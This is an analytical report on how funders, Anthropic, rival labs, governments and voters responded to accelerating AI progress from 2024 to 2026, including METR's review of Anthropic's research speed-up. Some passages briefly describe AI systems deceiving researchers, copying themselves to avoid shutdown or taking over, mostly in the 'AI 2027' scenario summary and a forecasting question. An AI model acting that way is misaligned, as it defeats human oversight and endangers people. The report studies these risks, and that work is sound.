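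Other funders followed different paths. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. According to Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund went from $5 million or $6 million a year to $1.2 million in 2025, and closed in August 2026. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy work. Both funds gave less in 2025, which suggests that shorter timelines were not the main influence on safety budgets. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the expected 2026 total, so the field's growth largely reflects the decisions of one foundation.

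### People who do not believe the forecast

Berger changed his mind over several years of watching AI improve. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, tested whether argument could change people's minds faster. Its 2024 report *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an eight-week project with 11 AI specialists who were worried about the technology and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events. The participants discussed their reasons and looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds.

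The worried group put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved substantially towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar body would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if the answer was yes, and the other group would be reassured if it was no. But the participants' estimates implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

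The two groups were much closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity, through extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the worried group gave 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon the danger would come, so forecasts of AI progress should be especially relevant to them, yet two months of discussion barely moved either side. The study can't show how funders would react, because it had only 22 participants and none of them had to divide up a budget during the project.

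In a larger tournament that the institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Berger cites the institute's finding that specialists had predicted the pace of progress better than superforecasters. In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys a large group of experts repeatedly. The surveys can show when beliefs change, but they would also have to cover grants, jobs and budgets to show whether behavior changes in response.

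Funders can also respond to disagreement by paying for better evidence. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for capability evaluations, with typical grants of $200,000 to $5 million. Its case for funding them rested more on experts' wide disagreement about what AI would soon be able to do than on any one forecast date. Governments and companies with different timelines can still agree on capability thresholds if someone can measure the capabilities reliably.

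### How a shorter timeline should change a safety budget

Money that is still in the bank when transformative AI arrives can no longer help anyone prepare for it. A simple model shows how strongly this should affect a budget. Suppose that the yearly chance of arrival is always h, and that each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount to how well prepared the world is. If x_t is spending in year t, a funder should choose the spending plan that gives the highest value of

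Σ (1 − h)^t ln(x_t)

The factor (1 − h)^t is the chance that transformative AI has not yet arrived and spending can still help. The best plan is to spend a share h of the remaining money each year, regardless of the interest rate.

A shorter timeline also favours projects that pay off quickly. The last column compares a benefit that arrives in seven years with an equally large one that arrives in one year:

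| Even chance of arrival within | Share of the fund to spend each year | Value of the seven-year benefit relative to the one-year benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 3.4% | 81% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 66% |
| 5 years | 12.9% | 44% |

Cutting the timeline from 20 years to five almost quadruples the right rate of spending and nearly halves the relative value of the slow project.

Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer published a more realistic model in October 2022. In it, funders earn interest on their money and spend it on research and on influence over how people develop AI. Spending too much in one year brings diminishing returns, and both research and influence can lose value over time. The chance of a good outcome depends on how much of each exists when AGI arrives, and nobody knows in advance when that will be. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders as a group should spend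 at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that actual spending was at most 3%.

If Christiano was right that a day of safety work is worth more close to the arrival of powerful AI, funders have a reason to save some money for that period. Coefficient Giving instead holds that money is worth more now than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. The two positions are compatible if funders pay early for things that take time to build, such as research teams, and keep a reserve for things they can buy at short notice, such as computing power.

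When timelines shorten, training newcomers is the obvious thing to cut. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project that became MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. MATS began with five fellows and no permanent staff. It now takes around 100 people at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its former fellows work full-time on AI safety and security. That success took years, so a funder who expected transformative AI by 2022 would have been right, given that belief, to turn the project down.

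Funders have not cut training overall. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, grew from 6 to 20 staff in six months of 2026 and planned to reach about 50 within a year. It offers up to $200,000 to people who switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity, which should produce results sooner than funding a doctorate. The Future of Life Institute, another safety charity, has paused its PhD fellowships while it reassesses them. The grants and the pause are both consistent with shorter timelines, but Manifund's account of them does not link either to a forecast.

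### Supervisors, slow grants and unfinished projects

When Cotra's timeline shortened in 2022, Open Philanthropy had too few staff to adjust its grants in response. The foundation has since removed some of the delay. According to Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. The foundation approved $10 million for an institute led by Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after their first conversation. Grants have also become much larger. In 2026 the foundation approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on making AI do what people intend, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a safety laboratory.

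Coefficient Giving still says staff time is the main limit on what it can do, and said in September that it was hiring aggressively. A month later its careers page listed no open roles, which may only mean that a round of hiring had closed. Manifund estimates that the equivalent of about 75 of Coefficient Giving's 217 staff work on AI safety, including a share of those in operations and communications. If the foundation's giving reaches $1 billion a year, each of them will handle an average of more than $13 million a year.

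Other funders have made uneven progress. BlueDot decides on its smallest grants in five days on average. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round suffered from confusion and delays, as the head of the company that runs it acknowledged. Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mainly funds academic research, was due to choose the winners of two AI safety competitions in the summer and had announced none by November.

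Speeding up grants is easier than training experienced researchers. Fellowship programmes may train more than 2,000 people in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed in the 2025 count, and organisations struggle to find senior staff to supervise them. They also compete with AI companies for staff. Berger wrote that some of the people his foundation tries to recruit could earn millions of dollars a year at those companies. Three of the foundation's longest-serving AI strategists left in 2025, including Cotra, who wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she now works at METR.

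Money can make up for some of this. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries. Redwood had about ten full-time technical staff in the 2025 count, so a grant of roughly $35 million a year would let it grow quickly, run much more expensive experiments, or both. But if part of the money goes to paying the same researchers more, research will grow less than funding, though higher pay might keep some of them from leaving for an AI company.

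Projects already under way are slower to change. When 80,000 Hours shifted its focus to AGI, it went ahead with a general careers book because the text was nearly ready and it had a publishing contract. The larger grants also create commitments. Epoch AI's latest grant provides $68 million over three years, and the foundation that approved it thinks transformative AI could arrive before the grant ends.

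## Do safety-minded AI companies slow down when the evidence of danger grows?

Epoch AI and Redwood Research rely on grants, but Anthropic funds its work by selling the technology it warns about. Its founders left OpenAI and set up the company in 2021, promising to build advanced AI carefully, and it now makes some of the world's most capable models. Of the leading developers, Anthropic would be the most likely to slow down as evidence of danger accumulated, and in 2026 much of that evidence came from its own models.

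### The April warning

In April Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software, and that the company would not sell the model to the general public. It gave access to selected organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and the Linux Foundation, so they could repair their software before criminals had similar tools.

This was a real response to a capability evaluation, since Anthropic gave up sales of its best model. But the restriction applied only to outsiders. A chart of code written per person in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* shows that staff got Mythos Preview before the company announced it. In one internal test, each new model is given training code to speed up. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast. Limiting who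 can buy a model protects the public against misuse, but the company can still use that model to build the next one.

People disagreed about how much Mythos Preview helped Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had suggested that it made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a claim that the company would do equally well without AI if its technical employees did all their work, including thinking and meetings, four times as fast. The post's author thought a gain that large was very unlikely, but would have radically shortened their AI timelines if convinced of it.

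### From readiness to a call for a slowdown

*When AI builds itself* came out in June, days after Anthropic filed to go public. The company reported that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but said this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Claude's success rate on the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks had risen from 26% to 76% in six months. Anthropic said it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a halt by one company would only change who was leading.

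Anthropic's next model was already close to release. On June 9 METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5, which had solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. The 38 software tasks were too easy to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It judged the model to be roughly in line with the existing trend.

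On September 12, a few days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026), Amodei had concluded over the previous few months that investing in risk prevention was not enough and that developers also had to improve their models more slowly so that prevention could keep up. His first concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026).

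Amodei also warned in the essay that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026). That would be March 2027 at the earliest.

The slowdown depended on others, and Anthropic's only unilateral promise was to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. When Anthropic published figures on its research and computing power that month, it said it would expect them to shift "if there were coordination on pacing the frontier". About two weeks after the essay, it published the system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5.

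### How a threshold turns a test into a precaution

Capability thresholds should make restraint less dependent on appeals like Amodei's. A company sets them before any launch is at stake, then tests each new model. If a model reaches a threshold, or the company can't rule out that it has, the company must have the corresponding precaution in place before the model goes into use.

In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would meaningfully help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It still released the model, but with better protection against theft and with classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading of the company's latest safety document, describes an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that Anthropic had not noticed at the time. The company raised its earlier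 risk rating for these weapons as a result.

In the original 2023 policy, Anthropic went further and promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make its safeguards adequate in time. It dropped this promise in February 2026, and Jared Kaplan told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is harder to act on than one for AI that helps people make weapons. No classifier can solve the problem, because the dangerous activity is the company's own research. The company's remaining options are tighter security, closer oversight of AI agents, or slower research.

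Anthropic's current version of this threshold, a doubling of the pace of progress with AI as a plausible cause, took effect in July 2026. The contents page of the company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists it as an update since the February report. A company that writes, measures and revises its own threshold can move it as its models get close, although a revision can also be an improvement. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and broad questions, and its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. The July threshold covers that possibility.

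### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR started work at Anthropic on August 12, a month before Amodei's essay, and finished on October 29. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff interviewed roughly 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not test the unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

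METR's main public measurement used Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI. The index gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty level, which together predict how well the model does on that benchmark. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It calculated the acceleration by dividing the annual rise in scores after that date by the annual rise before it.

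Including unreleased models made a large difference to the result. Mowshowitz writes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Adding internal models, which METR dated from the day most employees could use them, made a lasting change in the rate of progress look more plausible.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
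|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Other assumptions and choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed spread of task difficulty. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the lower figure of 1.4 may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before October 2025 could also make its later progress look faster. All these figures describe well-specified tasks with checkable answers, and nobody knows how far they apply to messier work.

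METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors had mattered a lot in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the change. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher described trying many more ideas because each no longer took a day or two to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

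Cotra worked out what a doubling would require. Suppose that better algorithms and more computing power used to contribute one unit of progress a year each. Doubling the total from two to four, with computing power still contributing one, means that algorithms must contribute three. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, progress on algorithms is proportional to

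√(labour × computing power)

and tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra allowed for uncertainty with a range of four to nine times, then raised her estimate to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

If Cotra is even roughly right, a company now loses much more by slowing down alone than it used to. If it stopped using its best model for research while rivals kept using theirs, it would lose most of its research speed.

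### What the redactions protected

METR had the final say on its conclusions, but it could print only the evidence that Anthropic allowed. Anthropic said the missing details could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, also said on the company's behalf that they were commercially sensitive. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of its conclusions matched his own.

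The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Outsiders can examine the index and dispute the 1.9 figure, but they can't check why METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to the acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check that finding either, so anyone deciding how urgently to act on it has to trust METR's judgement.

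Rivals still learned that progress had become faster and that AI is probably the main reason. The redactions kept the method secret, which may have slowed imitation without removing the incentive for it. OpenAI's reaction to the Navier–Stokes rumour suggests that a developer with the means to respond may not need to know the method.

The lack of redactions in an earlier review makes it look more open than it was. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) stated in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic had made no redactions. But they had worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. In November METR saw far more, so Anthropic had more to remove.

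Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. One member of the November team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR has still criticised Anthropic in public more than once, which is some evidence of independence but doesn't give METR the power to stop a model's release.

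### Had the July models crossed the threshold?

Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI had greatly increased research speed but had not doubled it, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The private version of its risk report was less definite. According to Brinsa, the central estimate there was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from one of the private report's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

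In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Both can be true, because an early-warning threshold should be crossed before the danger is high. If a company waits until it is sure that the factor is above two, the warning comes late, and with estimates as uncertain as METR's, it may never be sure. A cautiously worded rule would treat the threshold as crossed unless the evidence showed otherwise, as Anthropic did with Opus 4 and weapons in 2025. In August, however, Anthropic publicly treated the threshold for this factor as not crossed, despite the uncertainty.

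A technical argument supports Anthropic's side. The threshold compares current progress with the fastest pace Anthropic sustained before AI helped much, whereas METR's November estimate used the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. If that period included slow months, METR's ratio would be higher than the one in Anthropic's policy. A 10% difference would be enough to bring a figure of two below the threshold.

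The public learned of METR's doubt on November 5, 16 weeks after July 15. If progress had doubled in speed, Anthropic made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in 32. By November 5, the company had also written in its stock-market filing that it might soon meet the threshold.

### How rivals replied

In April Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos Preview. The accusation is somewhat plausible, because Anthropic was describing a danger while offering large companies a tool against it, and the publicity made its model look like the most powerful in the world. But the warning could be true even if Anthropic profited from it, since the model did find serious flaws and Anthropic turned away many customers who wanted it.

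The charge is less convincing because, within weeks of the announcement, OpenAI was limiting a cybersecurity model of its own to vetted defenders. It may have reached the same view of the danger independently, or it may not have wanted to leave those customers to Anthropic. Both companies restricted access, but neither announced that it would train its next model more slowly. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy has also allowed the company to relax some requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

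By September the rivals sounded much friendlier, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all wrote on social media that they agreed with Amodei about the need to slow down. Isaac notes that Musk's company SpaceX had been increasing its spending on AI. In November OpenAI released its loss figures and proposed common limits, but still left the first limit undecided.

The same developer thus dismissed one warning as marketing and endorsed the next. But in April Anthropic was claiming an advantage over its rivals, whereas in September it was asking everyone to slow down, so no company would fall behind by agreeing. Posting agreement on social media also required no sacrifice. Ding's model assumes that a warning tempts a rival to speed up, but these replies don't show whether OpenAI sped up.

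### Coordination, competition or staying at the frontier

Anthropic's conduct has at least three possible explanations. It may be willing to slow down only if its rivals do too, as it says. Competition may outweigh its stated aims. Or it may sincerely believe that a careful company makes AI safer by staying at the frontier. These are its main decisions of 2026:

| Month | What Anthropic did | Did it slow development? |
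|---|---|---|
| February | Dropped its promise to stop training without adequate safeguards | No |
| April | Restricted access to Mythos Preview | No, staff kept using it |
| June | Set out its conditions for a pause and prepared Mythos 5 for release | No |
| September | Called for a slowdown, then brought out Opus 5.5 | No visible effect |
| November | Delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks | Yes, at least briefly |

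METR's finding that Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development can't show whether the company ignored its own advice to slow down, though it is popular as evidence against the company. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts the finding with Amodei's appeal for a slowdown. But METR measured progress since October 2025, and only about seven weeks of its investigation came after his essay.

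The need for coordination explains why Anthropic published the June report and the September essay without slowing down alone. If that need is the obstacle, development should slow once rivals agree. Rivals did agree in September, at least in words, but in late November OpenAI was still only proposing a limit. Anthropic could reply that it had asked for verifiable restraint and that social media posts are not verifiable. But if Anthropic acted alone in the November delay, some restraint was possible without a deal.

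The delay was also modest. Suppose an advance used to take Anthropic six months and now takes three. A six-week delay would bring that to four and a half months, which is still faster than before.

Competition best explains what happened in February, because Kaplan gave it as the reason, and it is also consistent with the redactions. It is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's decisions to withhold its best model from most customers and to let METR examine its research, since both had drawbacks for the company, even if they also helped its reputation.

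The Mythos Preview episode supports the case for staying at the frontier. Anthropic found the flaws first, so it could warn defenders before anyone else had a comparable model. A company that had stopped competing at the frontier could not have given that warning or offered METR data on the fastest AI research. But this argument can justify almost any release, and a company that wanted only to win would also want to stay at the frontier.

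How Anthropic divides its computing power could help distinguish the two. If the company stays at the frontier for the sake of safety, growing evidence of danger should lead it to shift computing power from capabilities to safety, even while it continues to release models. In September, Anthropic published figures on how it divides its computing power, and METR had planned to check the split between capabilities and safety. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through the investigation, before METR had reached a conclusion.

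Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check whether companies have slowed down. Each company would log every job its chips run, and auditors would sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. In their illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of computing power without a slowdown. With one, it takes 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. They warn that companies could cheat a simple version of the system, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. Auditors with that accuracy could easily detect a drop from 66% to 20%.

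## Do governments and the public respond with precautions or with a race?

A government could order the audits that Dean and Larsen propose, and could require every developer to slow down, which none of them will do alone. The case for publishing AI forecasts depends heavily on whether governments use such powers. Paul Christiano expected clear evidence to affect policy more than investment. If policy responds less than he thought, or responds with subsidies for AI, his argument is much weaker.

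What officials decided, and whether they cited a forecast or a capability result as a reason, is a better measure of a policy response than budgets alone. A law that makes large developers publish their safety plans, for example, costs the state very little but may change how those companies spend billions.

### "AI 2027" and the vice-president

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published "AI 2027", a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. In the story, OpenBrain's AI systems program better than its best engineers by early 2027, then take over AI research and far surpass people by the end of the year. Douthat (2025), in *Will A.I. dominate everything by 2027?*, summarised this as an "intelligence explosion" within two years.

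During the story, China steals one of OpenBrain's models, and fear of China becomes the main argument against slowing down. When researchers find signs that the newest system is deceiving them, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to continue. The story has two endings, one for each result. If the committee votes to continue, the AI eventually kills everyone. If the committee votes to slow down, people keep control and later settle the solar system.

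In a May 2025 interview, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies*, US vice-president JD Vance told Douthat that he had read the scenario and was worried. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

Vance was more relaxed about jobs. Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* replied that house fires became a smaller problem only because people set up fire departments and wrote building codes. A year later, The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) said it was still unclear how his views might become policy. Nathaniel Persily of Stanford Law School told the magazine that no country seemed to have a thought-out plan for AI's effects on work.

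Nobody has traced a budget or a law to "AI 2027". The day after the Vance interview came out, the House of Representatives passed a bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known about the clause and would have opposed it because nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Her objection was based on uncertainty about AI's future, not on a dated forecast. The Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. In July the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", which promised faster permits for data centres and proposed testing advanced models for threats to national security.

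Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, thought the scenario could do harm. She told a podcast host in *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that forecasters help to shape the future they describe, much as venture capitalists can make a company win by investing heavily in it. A friend of hers in AI safety had found the story discouraging. Huang wanted it to show readers where they could change the outcome, and thought it should have come out only when its policy recommendations were ready.

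According to Huang, Kokotajlo replied that the authors didn't want a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted they would have that much influence. He preferred a broad public debate to asking a few powerful people to act behind the scenes. Huang thought Kokotajlo probably underrated his own influence. The AI Futures Project published "AI 2040: Plan A", its proposal for restricting AI development, in July 2026, 15 months after the scenario.

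### A new Manhattan Project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot fund AI itself, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The programme would have given AI, cloud and data-centre companies multiyear contracts and given their supplies the highest defence priority.

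Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can shift the balance of power, and that China was racing towards AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely found no evidence in the commission's report for the claim about China. Helberg's argument resembles the one behind the missile gap, when Americans planned against what a rival might build.

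Congress did not create the programme over the next year. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years, private funding on a scale that a public programme would have struggled to match. That November President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, and he compared it in his order to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But it aims to use AI and the government's scientific data to speed up research, a much narrower goal than AGI, and there is no public evidence that the commission's proposal led to it.

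Legislators took forecasts of AGI more directly into account in a defence law passed in December 2025. The commitment was small, but the law required the Pentagon to set up a committee to prepare for AI more advanced than any existing system, including AGI, and to consider both how the military might adopt it and how to limit the risks.

### The secret warning about encryption

In 2026 the US government acted quickly on information that AI companies gave it in private. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The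 government was therefore responding partly to a forecast.

The administration asked the three companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it. VandeHei was unsure whether all of them agreed, but Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, cites two unnamed sources who said they had. One source said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and that Google's had nearly stopped in November.

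The public heard only on December 2, when the NSA warned that some important encryption was weaker than people had believed and urged a rapid move to newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Google and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, brought forward their own changes, and the price of bitcoin fell sharply. The government had begun responding about two months before this warning.

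In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and said these posed no immediate threat. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and were adding safeguards to stop models helping anyone develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to the newer encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They did not announce a pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In a podcast interview released the next day, Sam Altman said the government was right to make the decisions about such research.

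This is strong evidence that officials will restrain AI research when they see a specific danger, even without a new law. But the NSA has its own interest in secrecy. Geo News reports that the agency is considering a rule that would give it a first look at significant code-breaking results, along with security clearances for researchers who do sensitive work. A first look could help the NSA both warn defenders and read other countries' messages.

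Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, predicted that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research instead. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates also hold for cryptography, and Chinese researchers kept working, the pause used up about two-thirds of the American lead.

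VandeHei adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which he does not name. But in a public post that Rendall and colleagues quote, Trump insisted, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Anyone who judged the administration only by its public statements would therefore underestimate its precautions.

### Precaution, acceleration or both?

Britain's first large response to modern language models was partly a precaution and partly an effort to compete. In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, the government announced £100 million for a taskforce that would develop British expertise in such models and make them safe. The taskforce grew into what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. But in March 2023 the government had promised far more, about £900 million, for new computing facilities, including a supercomputer.

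California offers the clearest example of test results helping to shape a law. Its governor vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they reported that evidence of AI's potential to help people make weapons had grown in the three months since their draft, partly because of tests by OpenAI and Anthropic. Legislators revised a new bill to follow the group's advice, and the governor signed it in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A senator had introduced the bill before the experts reported, so the test results did not prompt it.

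The new law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power as a rough guide to what a model can do. Anthropic has since disclosed that most of its 2026 models were trained with fewer operations than that, although some of them advanced the frontier. A rule based on a past relationship between computing power and ability can become outdated even if legislators believed the forecast behind it.

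In October 2026, three weeks after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The force is meant to keep America ahead in AI and to protect Americans' interests, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The week before the announcement, AI executives had signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what powers the group would have.

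| Decision | What officials had in view | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| British taskforce, 2023 | Rapid progress in language models | Both |
| Commission's AGI proposal, 2024 | China's supposed race to AGI | Acceleration, but Congress did not adopt it |
| California's safety law, 2025 | Expert advice that drew on capability tests | Precaution |
| Pentagon committee, 2025 | The possible arrival of AGI | Both |
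| Super Intelligence Force, 2026 | American leadership and public protection | Both, with no stated powers |
| NSA's request for a pause, 2026 | Private results and a private forecast | Precaution, perhaps also an intelligence advantage |

In these cases, officials took their firmest precautions after seeing evidence of particular abilities, while the call for a crash programme relied on a claim about a rival. Six prominent decisions are too few to establish a general pattern, but they suggest that Christiano's argument holds better for capability evaluations, which were his subject, than for forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

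### Why worried voters may not change policy

Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether a nearer date for job-threatening AI makes the public demand more from government. In their experiment, some Americans read that such AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced, the forecast covered workers from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and rated their support for several policies, including limits on automation.

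People who saw the 2060 date worried more. The researchers also found a modest rise in concern about unemployment when they combined the three groups, but no change in support for the policies. People did not react more strongly to the nearer dates, which contradicts the common idea that a threat that feels close provokes a stronger response.

The experiment could have missed small effects. If its 2,440 participants were evenly divided, each group had about 610 people. A standard test comparing two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The effect was significant for 2060 but not for 2026, but this doesn't prove that the two dates had different effects. The survey also didn't follow participants to see whether their views changed later.

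Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on AI and automation with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Besides asking for opinions, they recorded whether participants signed real petitions on Change.org, which takes more effort than ticking a box but still very little. They found limited knowledge, widespread pessimism about jobs and substantial demand for government action, although AI had not become a strongly polarising issue.

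The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely American voters, in which majorities of both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation and 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. But respondents don't have to give anything up to support a policy in a survey. They can favour an off switch and then vote for a candidate who opposes one because they care more about prices or immigration. Votes and budgets are better evidence of what people will do, because a legislator who votes for a safety law may lose donors, and a government that funds AI testing has less money for something else.

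Answers also depend on how pollsters describe a policy. Before California's governor vetoed the 2024 bill, the AI Policy Institute's polls found majority support for it, while a poll for the state's Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found more opposition than support. Even a genuine majority may take years to affect the law. In ChinaTalk's *How AI becomes a political crisis*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht said before the 2026 midterm elections that many politicians in both parties were still "hiding" on AI. He expected them to see whether the issue had lost anyone votes before deciding what to support in 2027.

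### Can talk of a race create one?

Rendall and colleagues argue that forecasts of superintelligence can set off a security dilemma, in which each country's attempt to protect itself frightens the other into doing the same. If leaders believe that the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world, coming second looks intolerable. The resulting race could leave the United States behind anyway, lead to war, or produce an AI that nobody controls.

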